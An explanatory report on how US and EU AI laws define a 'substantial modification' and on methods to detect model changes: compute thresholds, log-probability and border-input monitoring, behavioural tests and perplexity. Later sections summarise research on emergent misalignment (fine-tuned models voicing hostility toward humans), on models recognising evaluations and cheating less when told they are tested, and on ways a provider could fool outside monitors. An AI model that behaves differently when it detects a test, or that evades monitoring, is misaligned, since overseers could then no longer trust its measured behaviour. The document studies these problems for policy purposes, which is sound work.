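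## Which AI laws already attach disclosure to a 'substantial' or 'significant' change?

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws under which a change to an AI system can trigger a duty to disclose, but they define the change differently. California's safety law leaves the definition to the companies it regulates, while its law on training data defines the change in terms of functionality and performance. The EU compares a changed high-risk system with what its maker planned, but uses computing power as a guide for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

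| Law | Who must act | Change that counts | What is then due | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Substantially modified", undefined | Public transparency report | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| California AB 2013 | Anyone who makes or substantially modifies a public generative AI system | Update that materially changes what the system does | Public summary of training data | None in the act itself |
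| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | "Substantially modified" | Public transparency report | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whoever makes the change | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | New conformity assessment | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, if higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | An outside company that modifies the model | "Significant change", indicated by a third of the original training compute | Documentation of the modification | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, if higher |

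### California's safety law

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it releases such a model. It must do the same for "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model".

Every frontier developer has to report basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages, kinds of output and intended uses. A large developer, meaning one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with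 a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded human control.

Under SB 53, the developer describes a modified model as if it were new and does not have to compare it with the old one. Under the FDA's rule, by contrast, the name "high oleic soybean oil" told shoppers how the oil differed and little else. Even if SB 53 had covered the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI could have published a complete report that listed the model's languages and its results on bioweapons tests without mentioning flattery.

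SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property" and "model weight", but not "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk that describes how the company decides when its models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". This fits the bill's overall design, since the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in July 2025 that the bill did not prescribe particular standards for companies' safety plans and only required companies to explain their own.

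A large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to keep the framework vague. Suppose one company promises a new report whenever a model's score on a set of biology tests rises by five points, and another promises a new report whenever it judges that risk has meaningfully increased. If both companies' models gain six points and neither company publishes a report, California's Attorney General has a clear case against the first company but a weak one against the second.

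Smaller frontier developers have even more freedom. They must publish the basic report for a substantially modified model, but they do not have to publish a test for deciding when a model counts as substantially modified, and the act's penalties do not apply to them. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, so a deployer harmed by an unreported change cannot sue for them.

It is also unclear which parts of a product count. The duty applies to a version of a model, and the act's rule for counting training compute mentions fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and "other material modifications". A developer could reasonably conclude that a new system prompt or safety filter does not modify the model. But the act defines an AI model broadly, as a "system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, so the opposite reading is also possible.

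The compute threshold is much easier to apply. Because the count includes later training, further training can turn an ordinary model into a frontier one. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26. It must publish a report when it releases the updated model, however little the model's behaviour has changed.

Each year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. The California Legislature did not require the same review of "substantially modified", although outsiders would find a substantial modification much harder to verify.

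### California's law on training data

AB 2013 applies to many more companies because it has no compute threshold. Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a summary of the training data before making a new generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. The duty also covers systems and modifications released since the start of 2022.

This law defines its trigger. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a substantial modification includes new versions, releases and other updates that materially change what the system or service does. Pillsbury, another law firm, points out that a business could be a "developer" just by retraining or fine-tuning someone else's model. A bank that fine-tunes a model on transcripts from its mortgage helpline and then offers the model to the public may therefore have to describe those transcripts.

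The trigger does not fit the disclosure well, because the trigger depends on what the system does and the disclosure is about what went into it. If a developer compresses a model's weights and its answers get noticeably worse, that might be a substantial modification, but the developer would have no new training data to document. A developer might also retrain a model on a large collection of personal emails without materially changing its performance. The people whose emails were used would want to know, but the developer could argue that the trigger had not been met.

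AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so anyone enforcing it would have to rely on another law, such as California's unfair competition law.

### New York and the federal government

New York was still considering its own bill, the RAISE Act, when California enacted SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York bill in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amended act closely follows California's law and uses the same trigger, a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that has settled on a test for substantial modification in California will probably use it in New York too, unless a regulator or court in either state objects.

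Federal law could displace both. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The National Law Review lists SB 53's transparency reports among the obligations already in effect in 2026. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, so it does not override the state laws or create a legal duty to report a changed model.

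A federal statute might keep the trigger. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, has proposed a federal law that would require developers to publish a system card (a report on a model's testing and risks) with each model and update it "if models are substantially modified". Unless Congress defined that phrase, the gap in state law would extend nationwide.

### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has a fuller definition, in Article 3(23), but it covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, checking it against legal requirements, including those on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For hiring tools, the provider does the assessment itself.

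A later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), the modified system needs a new assessment. The provider can reuse tests and documents on anything the change did not affect, according to the EU's general guidance on product law. If a customer makes the change, Article 25 treats the customer as the provider.

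A change is therefore judged against the provider's plan, not just against the previous version of the system. A small change that nobody foresaw can meet the trigger even when a larger, planned one does not. Likewise, for systems that keep learning from use, changes that the provider predetermined and documented do not count under the Act. American regulators use similar plans for medical devices.

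The EU disclosure is also less public than California's. The provider has to register the system in an EU database, but most of the new information goes into technical files for assessors and authorities. A rejected job applicant would not learn from those files that last month's update had changed how the system ranks applicants.

### One hiring tool, changed five ways

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. The vendor has assessed the tool for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to choose existing staff for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. The tool's purpose, data and functions have all changed. If the original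 assessment did not anticipate any of this, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and taken on the duties of a provider.

The paper then changes one detail at a time, and the answers become much less certain. In the first variant, the retailer doesn't change the software but uses it to rank applicants for every job it advertises. A shift from one high-risk use listed in the Act to another would normally count as a new purpose. Here both uses are recruitment, so the answer may depend on how the vendor worded the original purpose. Ranking accountants looks like a new purpose if the vendor wrote "entry-level retail roles", but not if it wrote "job applicants".

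In the second variant, the HR department periodically retrains the tool on the latest twelve months of applications. It uses the same kind of data as before, but the tool may start to treat demographic groups differently. Suppose it used to shortlist 30 percent of men and 29 percent of women, and after retraining it shortlists 30 percent of men and 22 percent of women. Although the retraining was routine, the result may affect compliance. If the assessment had allowed retraining only while the gap stayed under five percentage points, it would not cover this change, because the gap is now eight.

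In the third variant, the HR department uses the vendor's own settings page to change how much each qualification counts and to lower the score needed for the shortlist, without adding any code or data. The vendor presumably foresaw that customers would use these settings, but it may not have tested every combination. For example, a retailer that gave great weight to years of unbroken employment might disadvantage parents in a way the vendor never examined.

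In the last variant, the retailer does nothing, but the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer version, which significantly affects how accurately the tool predicts a candidate's performance. CERRE concludes that the answer depends on whether the assessment anticipated the replacement. The case would be harder still if the vendor had called the model through an alias, because the model's developer could then change the hiring tool without the vendor choosing the date or even knowing about it.

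A provider therefore has to decide at the start how broad its assessment should be. A broader assessment requires more initial testing, but fewer customers and later updates then need reassessment. The trigger is much weaker if a provider can broaden the assessment just by writing that it expects "model improvements". It works better if the provider has to state which changes it expects and how much performance may change.

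The paper recommends that official guidance give criteria and worked examples, and that routine updates generally stay outside the trigger. CERRE's members include companies with an interest in that outcome, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that supported or contributed to the paper's series. But the paper acknowledges that many small updates can add up to a large change. It suggests that regulators consider checking the combined effect periodically, although this would add to companies' costs.

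### Changes that the EU definition handles badly

Comparing each system with its own plan works less well when one system feeds another. The same paper describes a hospital where one AI system scores a patient's risk before surgery, a second uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the level at which it alerts ward staff. The vendor of the first system recalibrates it on newer patients, as its plan allows. The score now means something slightly different, so the other two systems may work less well even though nobody has changed them. Each vendor could truthfully report that it had made no substantial modification.

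General-purpose assistants raise a different problem, because no conformity assessment has fixed their intended purpose. A company that builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot's API clearly gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The company's status is less clear if it gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in HR use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. Treating every such employer as a provider would impose heavy duties on companies that have changed no software, but ignoring the practice could leave a system with real influence over hiring outside the rules.

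It is also unclear how these laws treat tests on real users. Companies often send a new version to a small share of their users and compare the results with those of the old one. The Act exempts development work before a system reaches the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", for which high-risk systems must follow a separate procedure. If the old version is already on sale, regulators could regard such a test either as research on the next version or as the release of a modified system. SB 53 has a similar gap. Supplying a model to outsiders primarily to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a company could test a large change on many people before it had to issue a report.

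None of these questions has come up in enforcement, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026, postponed them. For systems classified by their use, such as hiring tools, the start date moved from 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, to 2 December 2027. For systems covered by product-safety law, such as those in medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

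Even then, Article 111 of the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. A company with an old hiring tool may therefore avoid the rules as long as it does not change the design significantly. This spares companies from reassessing products that were lawful when they sold them, but gives them a reason to delay improvements that would count as significant.

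### When a developer changes its own general-purpose model

For general-purpose models, the EU's treatment of a change depends on who makes it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model begins with the large training run that gives it its general abilities, and anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A developer could retrain and compress a model for two years and legally still have only one model. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as distillation and quantization make it hard to distinguish one model from the next.

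The developer therefore has duties when it updates its own model, however small the update. It must keep two sets of documentation current throughout the model's life. One covers topics such as training, testing and energy use, and goes to the EU's AI Office on request. The other goes to companies that build products on the model, and must help them understand what the model can and cannot do. The developer must also publish a summary of the model's training data, but the guidelines refer to a separate template for when that summary needs an update.

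Developers of the most powerful models must also keep assessing systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The guidelines call for continuous checks, with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions.

As written, the duty to keep documentation current covers more changes than California's trigger, because even a small change can make a document wrong. But the guidelines do not specify how quickly the developer has to correct it, or how large an error must be to require correction. According to the European Commission, the documents for companies that build on a model cover its intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. A model could become much more sycophantic without making any of those entries false, although the developer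 might still have to mention the change because the documents are also meant to explain the model's limitations. The public does not receive either set of documents.

These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

### When another company changes the model

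Under the Commission's guidelines, an outside company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities ...". The indicative threshold is modification compute equal to a third of the compute used to train the original. An outside company that uses half the original training compute to modify a model therefore becomes a provider, but if the original developer does the same, the result still counts as the same model.

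The threshold is a fraction because a large model needs more compute than a small one to learn from the same data. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data, so with the same number of weights, a third of the compute means about a third as much data.

Few companies will come near that amount. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, and a bank fine-tunes it once on 5,000 helpline transcripts of 2,000 tokens each. The bank uses 10 million tokens, whereas a third of the original amount would be about 5 trillion. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently qualify and describes the criterion as mainly "forward-looking". Whether so little training can still change a model's behaviour significantly is a separate, technical question.

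If an outside company cannot reasonably find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount. The threshold then becomes a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for other general-purpose models.

The substitute can produce odd results, because the same modification can count as significant or not depending on what the modifier knows. If a model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a company that knows this can use up to 10^25 operations to modify it before meeting the criterion, while a company that doesn't know meets it at about 3.3 × 10^24. The gap is about ninetyfold for a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the presumption of systemic risk. A company that knows the figure meets the criterion at 3 × 10^24 operations, and one that doesn't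 meets it at 3.3 × 10^22. This may encourage companies to ask developers for the number.

Many customers fine-tune a model through the developer's API and never hold the weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be important in deciding who modified the model. A customer that supplies the data might therefore not be the modifier, in which case the change would count as part of the developer's own model.

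A company that does become a provider has to document only the modification, including the new training data. This is the only duty among these laws that directly requires a description of what changed, which is what a deployer comparing two versions would most want to know. But it applies to almost nobody. The original developer, who makes most of the changes people notice, only has to keep its general documentation current. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider also has to notify the Commission and take on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk.

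The Commission's accounts of the rule differ in emphasis. In its guidelines, it calls the one-third figure "indicative" and requires a judgment in each case, so a smaller modification could still count if it greatly changed what the model could do. In its published answers to common questions, it instead tells companies that they become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third. Companies will prefer the second version because they can calculate whether they have passed the threshold. Neither version binds the EU's Court of Justice, which has the final say on what the Act means.

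### How companies classify their own releases

AI companies were deciding which releases needed a report before any of these laws applied to them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. When OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in May, Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, argued that GPT-4.1 added no new kinds of input or output and was no more intelligent than o3, an existing OpenAI model.

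That is a reasonable test if a system card is meant to warn of new dangers. It is less useful to a deployer who is about to move a product from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and wants to know what will change. OpenAI also used "frontier" to mean its most capable models, whereas SB 53 now uses the word for any general model above a fixed amount of training compute. Under California's definition, a model can require a report even if it is not its developer's most capable.

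SB 53 was supposed to make companies explain such judgments in advance. Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI now uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both California and the EU, but it has no test for when a model is "substantially modified". The closest passage explains when OpenAI will update its report on a model that falls under the EU's AI Act.

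In that passage, OpenAI commits to an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for treating the model's risks as acceptable has been "materially undermined". Its examples include a serious incident and further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. It will also consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It will not consider one necessary if capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is about as safe as before or safer.

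The six-month check usefully measures change since the last updated report, so small improvements can together require a new report even if none would alone. But OpenAI decides what is "material", and the framework sets no numerical threshold. The exception for an imminent new model could also leave users of the old model with an outdated report, since many deployers keep using a model after its successor appears.

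A critic could argue that OpenAI has not described the test that SB 53 requires. OpenAI might answer by pointing to another part of its framework, under which it may run brief evaluations when it releases an updated model, or has reason to think a model's risks have materially changed, to help it decide whether to update the report. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) similarly provides for smaller evaluations at "trigger points", along with a full risk assessment at least once a year. Such evaluations are a sensible way to look for change, but they are incomplete as a legal test because OpenAI's framework does not specify what result would make a new report necessary.

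The best-known dispute under SB 53 so far concerned safeguards, not whether a release was substantially modified. The law requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's published framework therefore required special protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company did not appear to have adopted them.

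OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It argued that the extra protections were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", and pointed out that it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but outsiders got the clarification only once the model was out.

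A company could use the same defence in a dispute over "substantially modified", because it would have written the test, applied it to its own model and then explained what it meant. Food producers also made the first judgment about whether their products were materially different, but they applied the FDA's standard, not their own.

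## Can a significant change in an AI model be measured?

If the test for whether a company has "substantially modified" a model is a number that outsiders can check, the company has less room to argue about the result. Regulators could count the compute used to make a change, compare statistics on the model's output before and after, or test its behaviour. Compute and output statistics are easy to collect but are poor measures of whether a change matters to anyone. Behavioural tests measure this more directly, but they are much harder to run well.

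### Compute and narrow fine-tuning

Take the bank that fine-tunes a model on 10 million tokens of helpline transcripts, after the developer trained it on 15 trillion. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight per token. If the model has 70 billion weights, the figures are:

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| The EU's indicative threshold, one third | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
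| The bank's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10^18 |

The bank uses less than a millionth of the original compute, and would need 500,000 times what it uses now to reach the threshold. The ratio is the same for a model of any size, because the number of weights is a factor in both amounts of compute.

An even smaller set of data can change how a model behaves on subjects the data don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and did not point them out. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. If each example was about 300 tokens long, the whole set was less than a fifth the size of the bank's data.

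One of their control experiments is an even bigger problem for a compute threshold. They kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The model trained on this version did not become hostile. The two training runs used almost the same compute, but only one produced a model that a deployer would urgently want to know about.

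Later experiments produced the effect with other data and smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the resulting answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

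These researchers chose bad data on purpose, and the bank's transcripts would probably have a less dramatic effect. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction data, with no harmful content, weakened its safety training. Fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could largely remove that training.

Compute is a practical trigger because a company can work it out from its own records before training starts, and nobody has to agree on which tests to use. It is also a fair guide to whether a new model is much stronger, although it is becoming less reliable as developers learn to get more from the same compute. But a company can edit a system prompt, tighten a filter or compress a model's weights with little or no training. The code update that led Grok to praise Hitler involved no training. Of the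 five test cases, a compute threshold would reliably catch only a new model released under an old name.

### Detecting a change from a single letter

Outsiders cannot see a company's compute records, but they can send a model the same message every hour and watch for differences. Chauvin and colleagues did this with the letter "x" on 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes. Their method relies on the probabilities used to choose the model's reply, which contain more information than the reply itself.

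Before a language model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few. A probability of 50 percent, for example, has a natural logarithm of about −0.69. If nobody has changed the model, the numbers for "x" should be the same next week as today. In practice they wobble, because the model processes each request in a batch with other people's requests, and successive requests may go to different hardware. The method therefore tests whether the difference between two periods is larger than the normal wobble:

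1. Send the same prompt several times in each period, ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Average each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list.
3. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
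4. Put all the replies together, divide them at random into two equal groups, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
5. Count how often a random division gives an S at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value, and a small one suggests that the model has changed.

In symbols, S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|, where n is the number of tokens, and a_i and b_i are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods.

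Suppose a monitor collects four replies in each of two weeks and follows two tokens:

| Token | Week 1 | Average | Week 2 | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | −0.69, −0.70, −0.70, −0.71 | −0.70 | −0.79, −0.80, −0.80, −0.81 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| "I" | −1.59, −1.60, −1.60, −1.61 | −1.60 | −1.39, −1.40, −1.40, −1.41 | −1.40 | 0.20 |

S is the mean of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two labelled groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the labels swapped give 0.15. Exchanging one reply from each week cuts S to about 0.075. The p-value is therefore 2 in 70, or about 3 percent, below the usual cut-off of 5 percent. The monitor would report a change, even though the probability of "The" had fallen only from about 50 to 45 percent.

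Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models, making 58 altered versions of each by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. Given one comparison in which the model had changed and one in which it had not, the method gave the changed model the higher score about 91.5 percent of the time on average. Guessing would give 50 percent. A rival method based on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 87.8 percent, and the margins of error overlap, so the new method may not be much more accurate overall. But it was far better at detecting very small changes. It could reliably detect the removal of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra test was reliable only when about one in 16 had been removed.

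The clearest advantage is cost. At the prices the researchers assumed for GPT-4.1, sending an hourly request with one or two input tokens and one output token costs 14 cents a year for each endpoint, while the algebra test would cost $332. With the cheaper method, a regulator, newspaper or deployer could afford to monitor every model it cared about.

The method can miss some changes, however. It was worst at detecting LoRA, a popular and cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and changes the model's weights much less. Turner and colleagues used LoRA to produce misaligned models, so a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. A filter that blocks questions about poisons would probably leave the reply to "x" untouched. A company could also shorten its model's answers by making it stop sooner, without affecting the first token.

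Companies can also make the monitoring harder. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many AI companies, only 164 returned log probabilities. In September 2025, requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, which makes each check more expensive. A company that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the monitor's requests and return the old answers, though it would look very bad if caught.

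### A test that needs only text

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) worked without log probabilities by looking for "border inputs", which are prompts for which a model's most likely outputs are almost equally probable.

The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of token. At a temperature of 1, a model that scores two tokens equally picks each half the time. If an update raises one token's score by 0.001, the model picks that token 50.025 percent of the time, and detecting the change would take millions of requests. At a temperature of 0.0001, the same update raises the odds of picking that token to about 22,000 to 1, so a monitor that used to get a mixture of the two answers now gets the same one almost every time.

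Border inputs are easy to find. The monitor sends many random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most of the commercial services tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The monitor later repeats these prompts and checks whether the mix of answers has changed. In tests on altered models, this was about as accurate as using log probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. A further test covered 131 live endpoints from 34 companies.

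### A detected change may not matter

Both methods are so sensitive that a disclosure rule based on them would be triggered constantly. The log-probability method can sometimes detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation, and both can react to new hardware or software even when customers would notice no difference. In one case, the host Chutes began returning different tokens with the same probabilities as before. Chauvin and colleagues thought this was probably a superficial change in how the service converts between text and tokens.

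Raising the threshold would remove some of these alarms, but S would still measure how far the probabilities have moved, not how much the change matters. S could be large for a model that starts its reply to "x" with "Hello" instead of "Hi", and almost zero for a model trained to insert flaws into code only when it sees a certain phrase. This is a little like testing sugar for modified DNA, where a positive result shows that the DNA is present but not how it affects the person who eats it.

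A cheap alarm is still useful because it can show when to look more closely. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse and went undetected for weeks. At the peak, they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outside monitor might have caught them sooner. It could also catch a company quietly altering a model snapshot it had promised to keep fixed. Chauvin and colleagues argue that companies should disclose any systematic change that affects outputs, because even a trivial one can stop a researcher from reproducing a result. That standard suits a technical changelog, but a public notice for every such change would make the important ones hard to notice.

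### Testing behaviour

A deployer mostly wants to know whether the new version refuses more requests, makes more mistakes or can do something dangerous that the old one couldn't. The obvious way to find out is to give both versions the same tests and compare the scores.

Someone has to choose the tests, and a change in anything they leave out will go unnoticed. OpenAI's required tests did not measure sycophancy before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so any threshold based on those tests would have missed the update's main effect. The right threshold also depends on what is being tested, because for dangerous capabilities the level a model reaches can matter more than the size of the change. A model that goes from 10 to 20 percent on a test of weapons knowledge may still be useless to an attacker, while a rise from 58 to 62 percent might take a model past the point where it gives real help.

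Chance also makes small changes hard to measure. If a developer asks each version a separate set of 500 questions and both get about 80 percent right, the margin of error on the difference is about five percentage points. Chance would then largely determine whether the result passes a two-point threshold. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,000 questions for each version. Asking both versions the same questions usually helps, because neither version can then get a harder set by chance.

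Changes in rare failures are even harder to measure. A model that gives dangerous instructions in response to one relevant request in 10,000 will probably give none in a test of 500 such requests. If an update makes these answers ten times as common, there is still about a 61 percent chance that the test will produce none. Over a million relevant requests, the update would raise the number of dangerous answers from about 100 to about 1,000.

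Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on an unchanged model, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will indicate a change. A law could require a second round of testing before a result counts, or a stricter cut-off for each test. Unless the law sets the rule in advance, a developer can dismiss an unwelcome result as noise, and a critic can pick the one alarming score out of 20.

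### Models that recognise the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in tests as it does in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Recognising a test sometimes affects a model's result. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models, the tools linked the model's sense of being tested to a choice it made. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and without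 that information nobody can correct the scores for this effect.

A small experiment on a related model shows how badly this can distort a comparison between versions. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of the model's behaviour.

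| | Fable 5.1 cheated | Fable 5.2 cheated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 57% | 34% | 23 points |
| With the line | 53% | 7% | 46 points |

The measured improvement is twice as large when the prompt indicates that the model's behaviour is being tested. A developer could truthfully report either figure. The experiment used one artificial task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Even so, a trigger based on cheating rates would have to specify the wording of the prompt as well as the task.

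Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose moved scores substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct or false. This may be why the line in peralice's prompt had such an effect, since it mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark.

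An update can therefore change a test score by changing how the model interprets the test's purpose, even if its behaviour in real work stays the same. The best remedy is to compare versions on samples of real use, as OpenAI has started to do for some of its safety tests. Outsiders can't easily repeat these comparisons, because the company holds the conversations and has to protect its customers' privacy.

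### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies should use perplexity, a measure that avoids some of these problems, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). The companies would agree not to go beyond certain limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. This proposal concerns the pace of development, but a disclosure law could also use perplexity to decide when a model had changed.

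Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A better model has a lower perplexity. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The model was, in effect, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss, which here is about 1.39. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data, or a perplexity of about 2.7.

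The measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become too easy. It is also taken before the model is trained to act as an assistant, so there is less reason to worry that the model will recognise a test and behave differently.

OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If a law had required a new report after every fall of 0.05, OpenAI would have had to report about every two and a quarter years at the old rate and every four months at the new one, whereas a fixed calendar would have kept the interval the same.

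But perplexity would have missed some of the largest changes of those years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, including training models to reason at length before answering. Similarly, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities.

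Open-weight models show the same pattern. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that reasoning models with the same perplexity became more capable over time, improving about half as fast as the best open-weight models (plausible range 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

Anthropic replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It published its own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main drawback is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to put more effort into that stage, which has alignment problems of its own.

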